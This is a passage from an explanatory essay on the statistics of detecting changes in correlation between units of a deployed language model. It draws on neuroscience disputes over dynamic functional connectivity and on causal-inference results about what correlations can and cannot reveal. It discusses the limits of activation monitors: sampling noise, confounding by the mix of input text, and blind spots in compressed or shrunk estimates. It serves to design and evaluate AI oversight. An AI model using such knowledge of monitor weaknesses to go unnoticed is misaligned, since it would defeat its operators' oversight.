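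The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a window at 5%, the operator must raise the threshold to about 5.2 standard errors. In a window of 64 tokens, a pair with a normal correlation of 0.3 would then trigger an alarm only if its estimate rose above 0.75 or fell below −0.35. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false alarms. It finds more real changes but also allows more false alarms.

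Methods that use the whole matrix at once have a different problem. Once the operator subtracts each unit's mean, 64 tokens provide only 63 independent deviations, so the matrix has a rank of at most 63. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the other 705 independent directions, which are weighted combinations of units. The Mahalanobis distance in effect divides by these variances, so the operator cannot compute it. The variance in the remaining directions is exaggerated. If all 768 units were independent with a variance of 1, random matrix theory predicts that the 63 non-zero eigenvalues (the variances along the matrix's main directions) would lie between about 6 and 20. The operator would therefore see 63 strong patterns of joint activity among unrelated units.

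### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

All these figures assume independent samples, but a paragraph about tax law is about tax law from one token to the next. If two units both drift slowly, each drift counts as roughly one observation, however many tokens it lasts, and two slow drifts can easily line up by chance. Let $\phi_x$ and $\phi_y$ be the correlations of each unit with itself one token earlier. If this dependence fades geometrically, $n$ tokens are worth about

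$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\phi_x\phi_y}{1+\phi_x\phi_y}$$

independent samples. With both values at 0.8, 64 tokens are worth about 14, and the 95% range around a correlation of 0.3 widens to between −0.27 and 0.72. If every unit were like this and the operator kept the three-standard-error threshold calculated for 64 independent samples, the number of falsely flagged pairs would rise from 795 to about 60,000.

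Real language models have strong dependence of this kind. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a token's activation vector they could reconstruct as a weighted combination of the vectors for earlier tokens. With 500 tokens of context, they could reconstruct up to 80% of the variance. Any 500 directions would account for some of that, but the activations were also much more structured over time than an artificial signal built to be *stationary*, meaning that its statistical properties stay constant.

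They also found that the dependence changes over the course of a text. The correlation between a token's activations and those a fixed number of tokens earlier varied with position, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily. In the stationary signal, both stayed nearly constant. An operator who compares the opening of one conversation with a baseline from the middle of others may therefore find a real difference in correlation caused only by position in the text.

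A short window can make the correlation between two signals appear to change even when the signals are perfectly regular. Leonardi and Van De Ville (2014), in *On spurious and real fluctuations of dynamic functional connectivity during rest*, show this with two identical, noiseless waves, one slightly behind the other. If the lag is an eighth of a cycle, the correlation over a full cycle is 0.71. But in a window much shorter than a cycle, both waves are nearly straight lines. They move in the same direction three-quarters of the time, giving a correlation close to 1, and in opposite directions the rest of the time, giving a correlation close to −1.

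Leonardi and Van De Ville recommend a window at least as long as the slowest cycle in the signals, or filtering out anything slower than the window. For example, a document that alternates between 200 tokens of explanation and 200 tokens of code has a 400-token cycle. An operator who uses 64-token windows would need to subtract each unit's slow drift first, or use windows of at least 400 tokens, which could no longer detect brief changes.

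### The dispute over the resting brain

The dispute in neuroscience concerns scans of people at rest. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which follows the activity of nerve cells slowly. Many scanners take an image only about every two seconds, so a ten-minute scan gives about 300 images, and neighbouring images are correlated. In *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, Laumann, Snyder and Gratton (2024) simulated realistic scans and found that they could not reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.7 in windows under two minutes. Distinguishing 0.1 from 0.3 required windows of about 50 minutes.

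Laumann and colleagues also surveyed 204 articles from 2022 and the first half of 2023. About 79% used sliding windows, typically 30 to 120 seconds long, and the median study had eight minutes of data per person. The sceptics conclude that most of the apparent change in correlation in such studies is sampling error.

Hindriks and colleagues tested how often a real change in correlation would be detected. They simulated pairs of regions whose true correlation drifted around zero, and measured how much the windowed correlations varied. When the drift had a standard deviation of 0.5 and a typical cycle of two minutes, they detected it in 69% of ten-minute scans. When the standard deviation was 0.1, they detected it in less than 10%. The best window was about a third as long as the cycle, but a researcher looking at real data doesn't know how long the cycle is. An operator has the same difficulty,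 because the best window for catching an attack depends on how long the attack lasts.

They then analysed real scans of three anaesthetised monkeys and 24 people. For each monkey they had 25 sessions and 94,830 pairs of regions. After correcting for the number of pairs, they found no pair whose correlation varied significantly, either within a session or on average across sessions. Given the simulations, this is weak evidence that the correlations were constant. When the researchers averaged the variation over each region's pairs, and then over sessions, they found significant variation in 213 of the 436 regions in one monkey and in all 66 regions in people.

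This result gives less reason for scepticism than the individual pairs do, but it is of limited use to an operator. Averaging over sessions can show that a region's correlations tend to vary, but not the minute at which they changed. An attack that happens only once also provides no other sessions to average.

### What a null model can rule out

*Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity* (Lurie, Kessler and colleagues, 2020) brings together researchers from both sides of the debate. They agree that any method for estimating changing correlations will return estimates that change. Researchers therefore have to compare these estimates with a null model, and the choice of null model determines what the comparison can establish.

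Hindriks and colleagues used phase randomisation. The researcher breaks each recording into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount, and adds the waves back together. The waves keep their sizes, which preserves each region's dependence on its own past. Both regions receive the same shift at each frequency, which preserves their overall correlation. But the shifts scatter any episode of unusually strong correlation across the recording. The researcher makes hundreds of copies this way and measures how much the windowed correlation varies in each. If it varies more in the real recording than in 95% of the copies, the researcher rejects the null model.

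Some earlier studies had shifted each region's waves separately, or paired recordings from different sessions. This removes the overall correlation, so the null model becomes a constant correlation of zero. A pair with a constant correlation of 0.6 might then fail the test because its correlation differs from zero, even though it doesn't change. Savva, Mitsis and Matsopoulos (2019), in *Assessment of dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI*, also used a second kind of null data. They fitted a model that predicts each region's activity from the recent past of all the regions, then generated new recordings from it by adding its prediction errors back in random order.

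Rejecting such a null model doesn't establish that the correlation changed. Hindriks and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that the data are non-stationary, which could be because one region's own activity changed or because the scanner became noisier. Strictly, it doesn't establish non-stationarity either, because phase-randomised copies have nearly normal distributions, whatever the original looked like. A network unit that is zero on most tokens and large on a few would therefore differ from its copies even if its statistics never changed.

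Failing to reject the null model doesn't establish that the correlation was constant, either. There may be too little data to detect a change, and, as Lurie and colleagues point out, "stationary" doesn't mean "static". Suppose a pair of regions switches at random between two states, spending half its time in each, and the correlation is 0.8 in one state and −0.2 in the other. The correlation averages 0.3 but is never 0.3 at any given moment. The process is still stationary, because the probability of being in each state is the same at every point in the recording.

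Lurie and colleagues describe a dispute over whether connectivity changes during resting brain scans. Laumann and others had argued from a measure of extreme joint values that the scans were consistent with a stationary process, and concluded that there was no evidence of changing connectivity. Later work showed that the measure was a poor guide to stationarity, and that common models of changing connectivity are themselves stationary. One such model is the *hidden Markov model*, in which unobserved states follow one another with fixed probabilities and each state has its own pattern of activity.

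### Moving heads and sleepy volunteers

Even a real change in the recorded correlations may have an uninteresting source. Laumann and colleagues list head movements of less than a millimetre and changes in breathing, both of which affect signals across the whole brain. Drowsiness is harder to deal with because it changes the brain's activity as well as the measurement. They cite evidence that a third of supposedly awake volunteers enter the first stage of sleep within three minutes when their eyes are closed. Only 8% of the studies they surveyed monitored their volunteers' alertness.

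The effects researchers hope to find are small by comparison. Laumann and colleagues describe a study in which nine people performed five tasks on each of ten days. Stable differences between people explained at least half of the variation in functional connectivity, while the effect common to everyone performing a given task explained about 5%. They argue that a passing thought is unlikely to affect connectivity more than a change of task does.

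The evidence on these nuisance sources is mixed. Lurie and colleagues cite one large study in which head motion had only a small effect on measures of changing connectivity. They also warn against treating alertness as mere contamination, since it is closely tied to attention and thought. But they count studies under anaesthesia among the strongest evidence against a link between changing connectivity and thought, because correlations in the brains of unconscious animals still switch between states.

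### The defenders' replies

The fluctuations do not seem to be only noise. Lurie and colleagues review studies in which people watched the same film or listened to the same story. The correlations in their brain activity rose and fell together, in step with events in the plot. Sampling errors would not do this, because they are independent from one person to the next.

Vidaurre, Llera and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural relevance of spontaneous, transient brain network interactions in fMRI*, made a similar argument about people at rest. They fitted a hidden Markov model with eight states to an hour of scans from each of 1,003 people, then used the way each person's brain moved between states to predict personal traits. For several measures of intelligence, this worked better than using the person's average correlations, and the advantage grew after the researchers removed what brain anatomy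 could explain. Models in which only the level or the variance of each region's activity could change made worse predictions, so the changes in correlation seem to have contributed to the predictions.

The predictions were weak, though several were statistically significant. The study corrected for head motion, but people could also differ in how readily they doze off. Its results depend on summarising an hour of data per person, so they show that the fluctuations contain information on average. Showing this is much easier than showing that a particular fluctuation was real.

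Hidden Markov models can also make the opposite error and miss real changes. Ahrends, Stevner and colleagues (2022), in *Data and model considerations for estimating time-varying functional connectivity in fMRI*, found that the model sometimes assigns a person's entire scan to a single state. In simulations, this happened when differences between people were large compared with changes over time, because the states then represented differences between people. In real scans, it happened mostly when the model had too few observations for its number of parameters.

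Both conditions could arise in a language model. Conversations about different subjects may differ more from one another than an attacked conversation differs from its beginning. A full covariance matrix for 768 units has 295,296 separate entries to estimate for each state, compared with 1,275 for 50 brain regions. Ahrends and colleagues reduced the problem by first compressing the data into fewer dimensions. An operator could do the same, but would miss any anomaly in the discarded dimensions.

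Another answer to the shortage of data is *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler target. With $S$ for the estimate, $T$ for the target and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the usual form is

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,T$$

Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance matrix with a weighted average of that matrix and a target, with the weights set by $\alpha$. If the target is a diagonal matrix of the units' variances, an estimated correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.3 at $\alpha = 0.5$. As long as every unit varied in the window, no direction then has zero variance, so the Mahalanobis distance can be computed. More refined versions use random matrix theory to correct each eigenvalue by a different amount. Shrinkage makes the estimates more stable by making them less responsive, so if the operator uses the reference matrix as the target, a real change in a short window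 will shrink along with the noise.

Change-point tests drop the fixed window and search for the moment at which the covariance matrix changed. In *Dynamic Functional Connectivity Change-Point Detection With Random Matrix Theory Inference* (Kim, Jeong and Chung, 2021), the test splits the recording at each possible time $t$. Let $A_t$ be the sum of squared deviations and their cross-products before the split, and $B_t$ the same sum after it. The largest eigenvalue of

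$$(A_t+B_t)^{-1}A_t$$

is the largest share of the total variation that any weighted combination of regions had before the split. If nothing changed and the split is in the middle, every combination should have roughly half its variation on each side, apart from chance. A combination with 90% of its variation on one side suggests a change.

The largest of many eigenvalues is high even by chance, so Kim and colleagues correct it using the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes how the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix varies. They compute the corrected value on both sides of each candidate split and pick the split with the greatest difference. To set the threshold, they shuffle the recording in blocks of consecutive images, which removes any lasting change but keeps most of the dependence between neighbouring images. They repeat the whole search on each shuffled copy, so the threshold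 also accounts for the number of splits they tried.

In simulations with 200 time points and either five or 20 regions, the method usually placed the change within five time points of its true position in about 60% of runs. In one setting, it did so in 65% of runs, compared with 7% for an older method. But the simulated change also doubled the variance of each region's noise, so the results do not show how well the test would detect a change in correlation alone. The test also needs at least as many samples as regions on each side of the split. A layer of 768 units would therefore need at least 1,536 tokens, and the operator could not detect the change until 768 tokens after it happened.

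### Variation without measurement noise

Some of these difficulties, such as head movement, don't arise in an artificial network. Software records the activations themselves, and running the same tokens through the same frozen weights gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The correlation in a window therefore describes that window exactly, but another window of equally ordinary text might not give a similar value.

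This also allows a control that brain researchers lack. The operator who saw correlations change on Tuesday after installing a new model on Monday night can run a fixed set of texts through both versions. If the correlations match, the change probably came from what customers were writing rather than from the update.

With the weights fixed, the variation between windows comes from the input, which can change correlations without any fault. Suppose two units each have an average activation of 0 on prose and 2 on code, with a standard deviation of 1 on either, and are uncorrelated within each kind of text. If a share $p$ of the tokens is code, their overall correlation is

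$$r = \frac{4p(1-p)}{1+4p(1-p)}$$

The correlation is 0.5 when half the tokens are code, 0.26 when a tenth are, and 0 when none are. The units respond to code and prose exactly as before, and only the mix has changed. A change of language or a switch from paragraphs to tables can have the same effect.

A deployed model may process millions of tokens a day, so an operator can reduce sampling error much further than a brain researcher can, but this also makes ordinary variation easier to detect. With 100,000 independent samples, a change in correlation from 0.30 to 0.32 would exceed the strict threshold of 5.2 standard errors. If the share of code rose from 10% to 12%, the correlation between the two units would rise from 0.26 to 0.30, which is more than ten standard errors. That change would be real but irrelevant to anyone looking for an attack. The objection about noise therefore applies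 mainly to short windows. In long windows, the stronger objection is that correlations in a healthy network really do change all the time.

An operator should therefore judge a change in correlation against how much the correlations vary among normal windows, rather than against a null model in which they are constant. The operator could divide the reference data into thousands of windows of the same length, record the largest deviation across all pairs in each, and raise an alarm only when a new window's largest deviation exceeds, say, 99.9% of those. This threshold allows for the number of pairs, the dependence between tokens and the units' odd distributions without a separate correction for each.

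Comparing a new window's correlations with the normal range in reference windows works only if the reference windows resemble the new one in every feature the operator considers harmless, such as language, subject, format and position in the text. If they mix many kinds of text, the normal range becomes so wide that the correlations during an attack could fall within it. If the operator sorts them into narrow categories, each category has fewer windows from which to estimate the range. And if the reference data include no Portuguese contracts, the operator cannot tell whether unusual correlations in the first one indicate a problem or are normal for such contracts.

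## The case that correlation cannot identify a cause

Suppose a rise in the correlation between units A and B from 0.5 to 0.8 triggers an alarm, and the operator uses suitable reference windows to rule out noise and ordinary variation. Some neuroscientists and statisticians argue that correlations still cannot identify the cause, however many tokens the operator collects. More data would reduce sampling error, but quite different causes can produce exactly the same correlation.

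### Four ways to get from 0.5 to 0.8

Suppose each unit adds up two signals. Both receive a shared signal $S$, and each also receives private noise, meaning variation that reaches no other unit:

$$A = S + E_A, \qquad B = S + E_B$$

The three signals are independent and each has a variance of 1. Variances of independent signals add, so A and B each have a variance of 2. Only $S$ contributes to their covariance, which is therefore 1, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt{2\times 2} = 0.5$.

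If the variance of the shared signal rises to 4, perhaps because the texts now differ more in whatever $S$ tracks, each unit has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

If both private variances fall to 0.25 instead, each unit has a variance of 1.25. The covariance is still 1, so the correlation is again 1/1.25 = 0.8.

Now suppose that the signals stay as they were but A begins to drive B with strength $w$, so that $B = S + E_B + wA$. The covariance grows by $w$ times A's variance, to $1 + 2w$. B's variance grows to $2 + 2w + 2w^2$, where $2w^2$ comes from A's own variance and $2w$ from the covariance that A already had with the rest of B. The correlation is

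$$r = \frac{1+2w}{\sqrt{2\,(2+2w+2w^2)}} = \frac{1+2w}{2\sqrt{1+w+w^2}}$$

Setting $r$ to 0.8 and squaring both sides gives $w^2 + w = 1.083$, so $w$ is about 0.65. The two units are interchangeable in this calculation, so B driving A with a strength of 0.65 would also produce a correlation of 0.8.

| What happened | Variance of A | Variance of B | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
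| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared signal grew | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Private noise shrank | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A began to drive B | 2 | 4.17 | 2.31 | 0.8 |
| B began to drive A | 4.17 | 2 | 2.31 | 0.8 |

### What the variances add

The last four rows have the same correlation but different variances. If the operator somehow knew that the starting model was right and that exactly one of these four changes had occurred, they could identify the change from the variances.

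In *Disambiguating brain functional connectivity*, Duff, Makin and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build a statistical test of whether the variances changed enough for an added signal to explain the change in correlation. If the added signal is private to each region, the new correlation must equal the old one multiplied by the old standard deviations and divided by the new ones. The same rule applies to a loss of private noise, and in the example above it gives 0.5 × 2/1.25 = 0.8.

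Other added signals are harder to identify. In one simulation, two regions started with a correlation of 0.58 and the standard deviation of each rose by 20%. Private noise lowered the correlation to 0.40 on average. A signal common to both regions raised it to between 0.64 and 0.71, depending on how the new signal related to the existing activity. When Duff and colleagues allowed any kind of added signal, the final correlation could range from about 0.02 to 0.86. The test can therefore rule out added signals only when the correlation changes a lot and the variances change little.

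Duff and colleagues then scanned volunteers who were resting, watching moving shapes or tapping their fingers. Added or removed signals could account for most of the significant changes in correlation between rest and the tasks. Finger tapping produced some exceptions, in which motor areas became more correlated with the cerebellum while the variances hardly changed. They conclude that researchers should be cautious about reading a change in correlation as a change in coupling.

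The test by Duff and colleagues does not distinguish one unit's influence on another from an input common to both. When A begins to drive B, it adds the signal $0.65A$ to B, and they note that stronger incoming connections can produce additive changes.

The full covariance matrix of two units also cannot distinguish a shared signal from a direct connection. At the starting point, A and B each had a variance of 2, and a shared signal gave them a covariance of 1. The same values arise without a shared signal if A has a variance of 2 and drives B with a strength of 0.5, and B has private noise with a variance of 1.5. B's variance is then 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Swapping A and B gives a model in which B drives A, which fits equally well. A loop in which each unit drives the other with a strength of 0.27 also fits, if each has private noise with a variance of about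 1.61. If the signals are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the covariance matrix determines their whole joint distribution, so no other statistic computed from A and B would distinguish these models.

Comparing the matrices from before and after the change doesn't identify the cause. Suppose A is an exact copy of a source with a variance of 2, and B receives half of that source plus private noise with a variance of 1.5. The variances and covariance are again 2, 2 and 1. If B's response to the source then strengthens from 0.5 to 1.15, its variance rises to 4.17 and the covariance to 2.31. These match the table's figures for A beginning to drive B, although here A has no influence on B.

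### More unknowns than measurements

The same argument extends to any number of units. Let $W_{ij}$ be the strength with which unit $j$ drives unit $i$, and let $e$ be the list of private signals. In a linear model the activations $x$ satisfy $x = Wx + e$, and solving for $x$ gives $x = (I-W)^{-1}e$. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the private variances, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = (I-W)^{-1}\,D\,(I-W)^{-\top}$$

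For A driving B with a strength of 0.5, this becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Razi and Friston derive the covariance between brain regions in the same form. Anyone who knows the influences and the private variances can compute the correlations by multiplying the matrices. Razi and Friston therefore hold that functional connectivity (the correlations) can be derived from effective connectivity (the influences), "whereas the converse is not true". The operator needs the converse, because they have the covariance $\Sigma$ and want the influences $W$.

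For a layer of 768 units, $\Sigma$ contains 768 × 769/2 = 295,296 distinct numbers. The unknowns are the 768 × 767 = 589,056 possible directed links between units and the 768 private variances, which total 589,824. There are therefore 294,528 more unknowns than measurements, one for every pair of units.

Johnson and Semnani (2025) explain the source of this freedom in *Characteristic Imsets for Cyclic Linear Causal Models and the Chickering Ideal*. The inverse of the covariance matrix can be written as $QQ^{\top}$, where $Q$ combines the links with the private variances. Replacing $Q$ with $QU$, for any rotation $U$, changes the links but not the product, because $UU^{\top}$ is the identity. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 independent angles, which equals the shortfall.

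Even if loops are ruled out, many different sets of links can fit the measurements. If the operator puts the units in some order and allows only links from earlier to later ones, there are 294,528 possible links and 768 private variances, which together equal the number of measurements. One set of strengths will then fit perfectly, but the same is true for every other order. *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2019) likewise shows that a graph linking every pair of variables without a loop can generate any distribution in its linear Gaussian model.

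The argument so far assumes that the operator has recorded every relevant unit. Neuroscientists can rarely do this, and Mehler and Kording (2018) consider it the decisive problem in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*. They argue that a single unrecorded neuron could produce any joint distribution of activity in two recorded ones. They also consider a linear network of $N$ neurons in which a researcher measures $K$ signals and how each correlates with the others one step later. The influence matrices that would give identical results form a family with $N^2-K^2$ dimensions. For 100 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives 10,000 measurements for more than a million unknown influences, so about 99% of the dimensions would remain undetermined.

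Leaving out far fewer units also makes the inferred connections less accurate. Mehler and Kording cite a simulation in which an algorithm reconstructed the connections perfectly from recordings of every neuron. When the recordings omitted 20% of the neurons, its score fell to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Markov equivalence

Correlations among three or more units do contain some information about the direction of influence. The standard account draws a graph with a point for each unit and an arrow for each direct influence, and assumes that the arrows form no loops. Such a graph implies that certain units are independent, or become independent once the value of another unit is known. Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences.

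*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives an example with three variables. In the chain A → B → C, A affects C only through B, so A carries no further information about C once B is known. The same is true of the reversed chain A ← B ← C and of A ← B → C, where B is an input to both A and C, and all three can produce identical data. A → B ← C differs from them because A and C are independent until B is known.

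A partial correlation measures how strongly two units are related after allowing for a third:

$$r_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{r_{AC}-r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C. Each of the first three graphs then gives A and C a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and a partial correlation given B of zero. In A → B ← C, the correlation between A and C is zero. If A and C each have a correlation of 0.6 with B, their partial correlation given B is (0 − 0.36)/0.64, or about −0.56. An operator who analysed only the texts on which B had a particular value would therefore find A and C strongly negatively correlated, although neither influences the other and they share no input.

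Verma and Pearl proved that two loop-free graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third. Correlations can reveal the direction of those arrows, and sometimes of others that follow from them. This requires that there are no unrecorded common inputs and that the correlations reflect the graph without coincidences, such as two influences that exactly cancel out. Verma and Pearl mention an argument that such coincidences have probability zero under reasonable assumptions. That argument is less reassuring for a trained network, whose weights come from optimisation rather than chance.

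The number of equivalent graphs, which differ only in the directions of their arrows, depends on how densely the units are linked. A chain of ten units has ten equivalent graphs, one for each unit that could be the starting point. If all ten units are linked to one another, there are no unlinked pairs whose arrows could meet at a third unit, so all 3,628,800 possible orders are equivalent. The residual stream gives each attention head a possible pathway to every head in later layers, so an operator who could not rule out most of those pathways would be close to the fully linked case.

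When a network contains loops, correlations may not even determine which units are linked. Johnson and Semnani give two graphs of four variables that can generate the same covariance matrices. Variable 1 drives variable 3 in one graph and variable 2 in the other. The other three variables form a loop in both graphs, but its direction is reversed.

Extra assumptions can sometimes distinguish between causal graphs that fit the same correlations. According to *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (2012), non-normal noise can make it possible to identify a single loop-free graph when normal noise would not, but this requires more information than a correlation matrix contains.

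### What the layer order settles

An operator of a transformer also knows the order in which its layers run. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014) gives a causal ordering as an example of an extra assumption that can distinguish Markov-equivalent graphs. If A is in layer 3 and B is in layer 20, B cannot drive A while the transformer processes a given token. This rules out both the causal model in which B drives A with a strength of 0.5 and the loop.

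Knowing that A came before B still leaves both the model in which A drives B and the one in which they share an input. Verma and Pearl describe a case in which the data call for an arrow from $a$ to $b$ but $b$ happened first, so the researcher can replace the arrow with a hidden common cause. Razi and Friston use a barometer to show that coming first doesn't establish influence, since it falls before the rain but doesn't cause it.

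Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a correlation between them at a given token cannot come from one affecting the other.

The order of the layers is weaker evidence of which unit drives the other when the model generates text, because each token it generates goes back through layer 3. An operator who correlates average activations across whole conversations therefore cannot rule out that B drives A.

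### Units without private noise

Recording more units can help rule out common input. According to Mehler and Kording, observation alone can establish that A influences B if the researcher measures a set of variables that blocks every other causal route into A, and A affects none of those variables. That set could include millions of neurons in a brain, but it is easy to find in a transformer. Everything that reaches a head in layer 3 comes through the residual streams entering that layer at the current and earlier tokens, and software can record them.

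But those streams also determine A's activation completely. To measure A's influence, the operator would need cases in which the streams were the same but A's activation differed. With frozen weights, no such cases exist, apart from rounding differences.

Suppose an earlier unit X feeds both A and B, and on every token A = 2X and B = 6X. B could be three times A with no direct input from X, six times X with no input from A, or A plus four times X. All three models fit every token the operator will ever record. If A had some noise of its own, the operator could tell them apart. When the noise raised A by 1, B would rise by 3 in the first model, stay the same in the second and rise by 1 in the third.

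The equations for the linear model usually exclude units that are exact linear combinations of other units. Such units always produce a covariance matrix with no inverse. Ghassami and colleagues assume that the matrix has an inverse, on the grounds that matrices without one have measure zero, which means that randomly chosen values would almost never produce one.

Most units in a real network are nonlinear, so their covariance matrix may have an inverse. If the operator predicts each unit from the others with a linear formula, the residuals will look like private noise. But the same streams determine the residuals of many units, so the residuals may be correlated, whereas the model requires private signals to be independent.

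Mehler and Kording accept that researchers should be able to recover the influences between neurons if they record all of them, know how each responds to its inputs, and the neurons are noisy. An operator with full access to a language model can meet the first two conditions but not the third. However, that access also lets the operator intervene in the model instead of only observing it.

### Setting a unit by hand

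An intervention creates variation that the network doesn't produce by itself. Setting A to different values stops the shared signal from affecting A, so if B still changes with A, common input cannot be the reason.

Take the four models that all gave variances of 2 and a covariance of 1. Among tokens on which A happens to be 2, B averages 1 in every model. The models differ only when the operator sets the value:

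| Model | B's average when A happens to be 2 | B's average when the operator sets A to 2 | A's average when the operator sets B to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common input only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A drives B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B drives A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each drives the other | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The rule about arrows that meet gives the same result. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) adds the intervention to the graph as an extra point with an arrow to the unit it changes. If B drives A, intervening on A makes two arrows meet at A, one from the intervention and one from B. If A drives B, only the intervention's arrow points to A. The two graphs were equivalent under observation, but with the intervention added they no longer are.

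To explain the rise in correlation from 0.5 to 0.8, the operator would repeat the intervention on reference text and on the text that raised the alarm. If A has begun to drive B, raising A by 1 has no effect on B in the reference text but raises B by 0.65 in the new text. If the shared signal grew or the private noise shrank, B doesn't respond in either text. The operator can then distinguish those two explanations by checking the variances of A and B, which rise if the shared signal grew and fall if the private noise shrank.

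Intervention benefits from the same lack of private noise that made observation so uninformative. The operator can run the same text twice, once normally and once with A set by hand. Everything that does not depend on A stays the same, so one pair of runs gives A's exact effect on B for that text. A neuroscientist who stimulates a cell has to average over many trials because the rest of the brain is never in the same state twice.

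Interventions also supply the measurements that were missing in the counting argument. Setting each of 768 units in turn and recording how the other 767 respond gives 589,056 numbers, as many as there are possible links. In the linear model, these are enough to recover every link. In a real network, the response can depend on the text and on the value the unit is set to, so the operator would need many more runs.

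If changing A changes B, A may still not act on B directly, since the influence may pass through other units. A lack of response doesn't rule out an influence either. Mehler and Kording warn that when researchers disturb a brain area and behaviour doesn't change, other areas may have compensated. An operator who finds that A now drives B still has to explain why, and the cause may be a sentence in the prompt. These problems also apply to patching and similar methods for language models.

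### Whether correlations can explain anything

Some philosophers go further and doubt that functional connectivity can explain anything. Carl Craver argued in 2016 that matrices of correlations between brain regions are evidence of how the brain is organised but do not explain how it works, because "the nodes aren't working parts, and the edges are only correlations". James Woodward has raised a similar concern. Kostić and Khalifa, in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, call this the "Wrong Stuff Objection" and reject it.

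Kostić and Khalifa argue that the objection confuses two roles that a correlation can play in an explanation. High winds that coincide with dry conditions help to explain a wildfire, even though the wind doesn't cause the dryness. The coincidence is part of what explains the fire and doesn't have to be treated as a causal link between wind and dryness. Kostić and Khalifa have argued elsewhere that some explanations are not causal, but here they accept their opponents' view that explanations must be causal or mechanistic, and try to show that functional connectivity can still contribute to one.

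Kostić and Khalifa's main causal example is a 2019 epilepsy study by Helling, Petkov and Kalitzin, who measured the average correlation between electrodes on patients' scalps. This average fell in patients who responded well to a change in their medication and rose in those who responded badly. In a simulated network of 128 units, the link between average correlation and seizures held whether the researchers varied connection strength or a property of the local tissue. Kostić and Khalifa conclude that excessive synchronisation across the whole brain causes seizures, and that the drugs intervene on it.

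Woodward's objection to an earlier version of this argument was that functional connectivity is an effect of the brain's wiring and dynamics, so it cannot explain the dynamics. Kostić and Khalifa reply that something can be an effect of one thing and a cause of another. They are right, but the drug evidence is weaker than they suggest. A drug that makes nerve cells less excitable could reduce both the correlations and the seizures without either affecting the other. The drug would then be a common input, and the relation between correlation and seizures would have the same ambiguity as the relation between A and B. The simulations make the link look more robust, but they do not include an intervention that changes only synchronisation.

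Even if Kostić and Khalifa are right about epilepsy, an operator could not use their argument to locate a cause. Their explanation concerns the average correlation across the whole brain, and they consider it a strength that the positions of the electrodes don't matter. They also say they don't assume that correlated regions influence each other, and that models of functional connectivity typically cannot show such influence. By analogy, an operator might find that a rise in the average correlation across a network helps explain its errors, and still not know which unit or input caused the rise.

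Mehler and Kording think the field's vocabulary encourages researchers to forget that correlation cannot identify a cause. In ordinary English, a "connection" joins two things and a "flow" moves from one place to another, but researchers use both words for results computed from correlations. Verbs such as "drive", "alter" and "promote" have the same effect. One of their examples is a 2008 paper of Kording's, which credited such methods with revealing a great deal about interactions between brain structures, rather than saying only that activity in some places was a good predictor of activity in others. They prefer a plain term such as "interregional signal correlations". If an operator sees a correlation and writes in an incident report that unit A "began to drive" unit B, engineers may be sent to inspect a unit that had nothing to do with the problem.

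Reid and colleagues share some of this concern but are more hopeful about correlations, because a correlation narrows the set of causal models that are likely to be true. In the example of A and B, it narrows the set only modestly. A reliable correlation of 0.5 means that the two units are probably linked, share a source or played a role in how the operator selected the texts, but it does not favour any one of these explanations over the others.

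## The case that timing and modelling assumptions can recover direction

Researchers who infer influence from recordings rarely rely on a correlation matrix alone. They also know when each unit was active, how long a signal takes to travel and sometimes which pathways exist. Each of these facts rules out some causal models that the correlations allow, and enough of these facts together may leave only one plausible model.

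Pairs of nerve cells offer some of the most convincing examples, because a synapse carries a signal in one direction after a short delay. According to *Circumstantial evidence and explanatory models for synapses in large-scale spike recordings* (2023), if cell A excites cell B through a synapse, B should become more likely to fire within 10 milliseconds of a spike in A, and the increase should last under 3 milliseconds. An increase that starts after 20 to 50 milliseconds and lasts more than 20 milliseconds fits a synapse poorly. The cells' locations and types can also support or weaken the inference. A cell in the retina is unlikely to have a synapse onto a cell in the spinal cord. Cells with broad spikes tend to excite their targets, so if A has broad spikes, a drop in B's firing after A fires would cast doubt on a synapse between them.

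Detecting a synapse requires many spikes. If a synapse raises the chance that B fires by $e$, then to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need to record about $N$ spikes from A, where

$$e \approx \frac{1.4}{\sqrt{N}}$$

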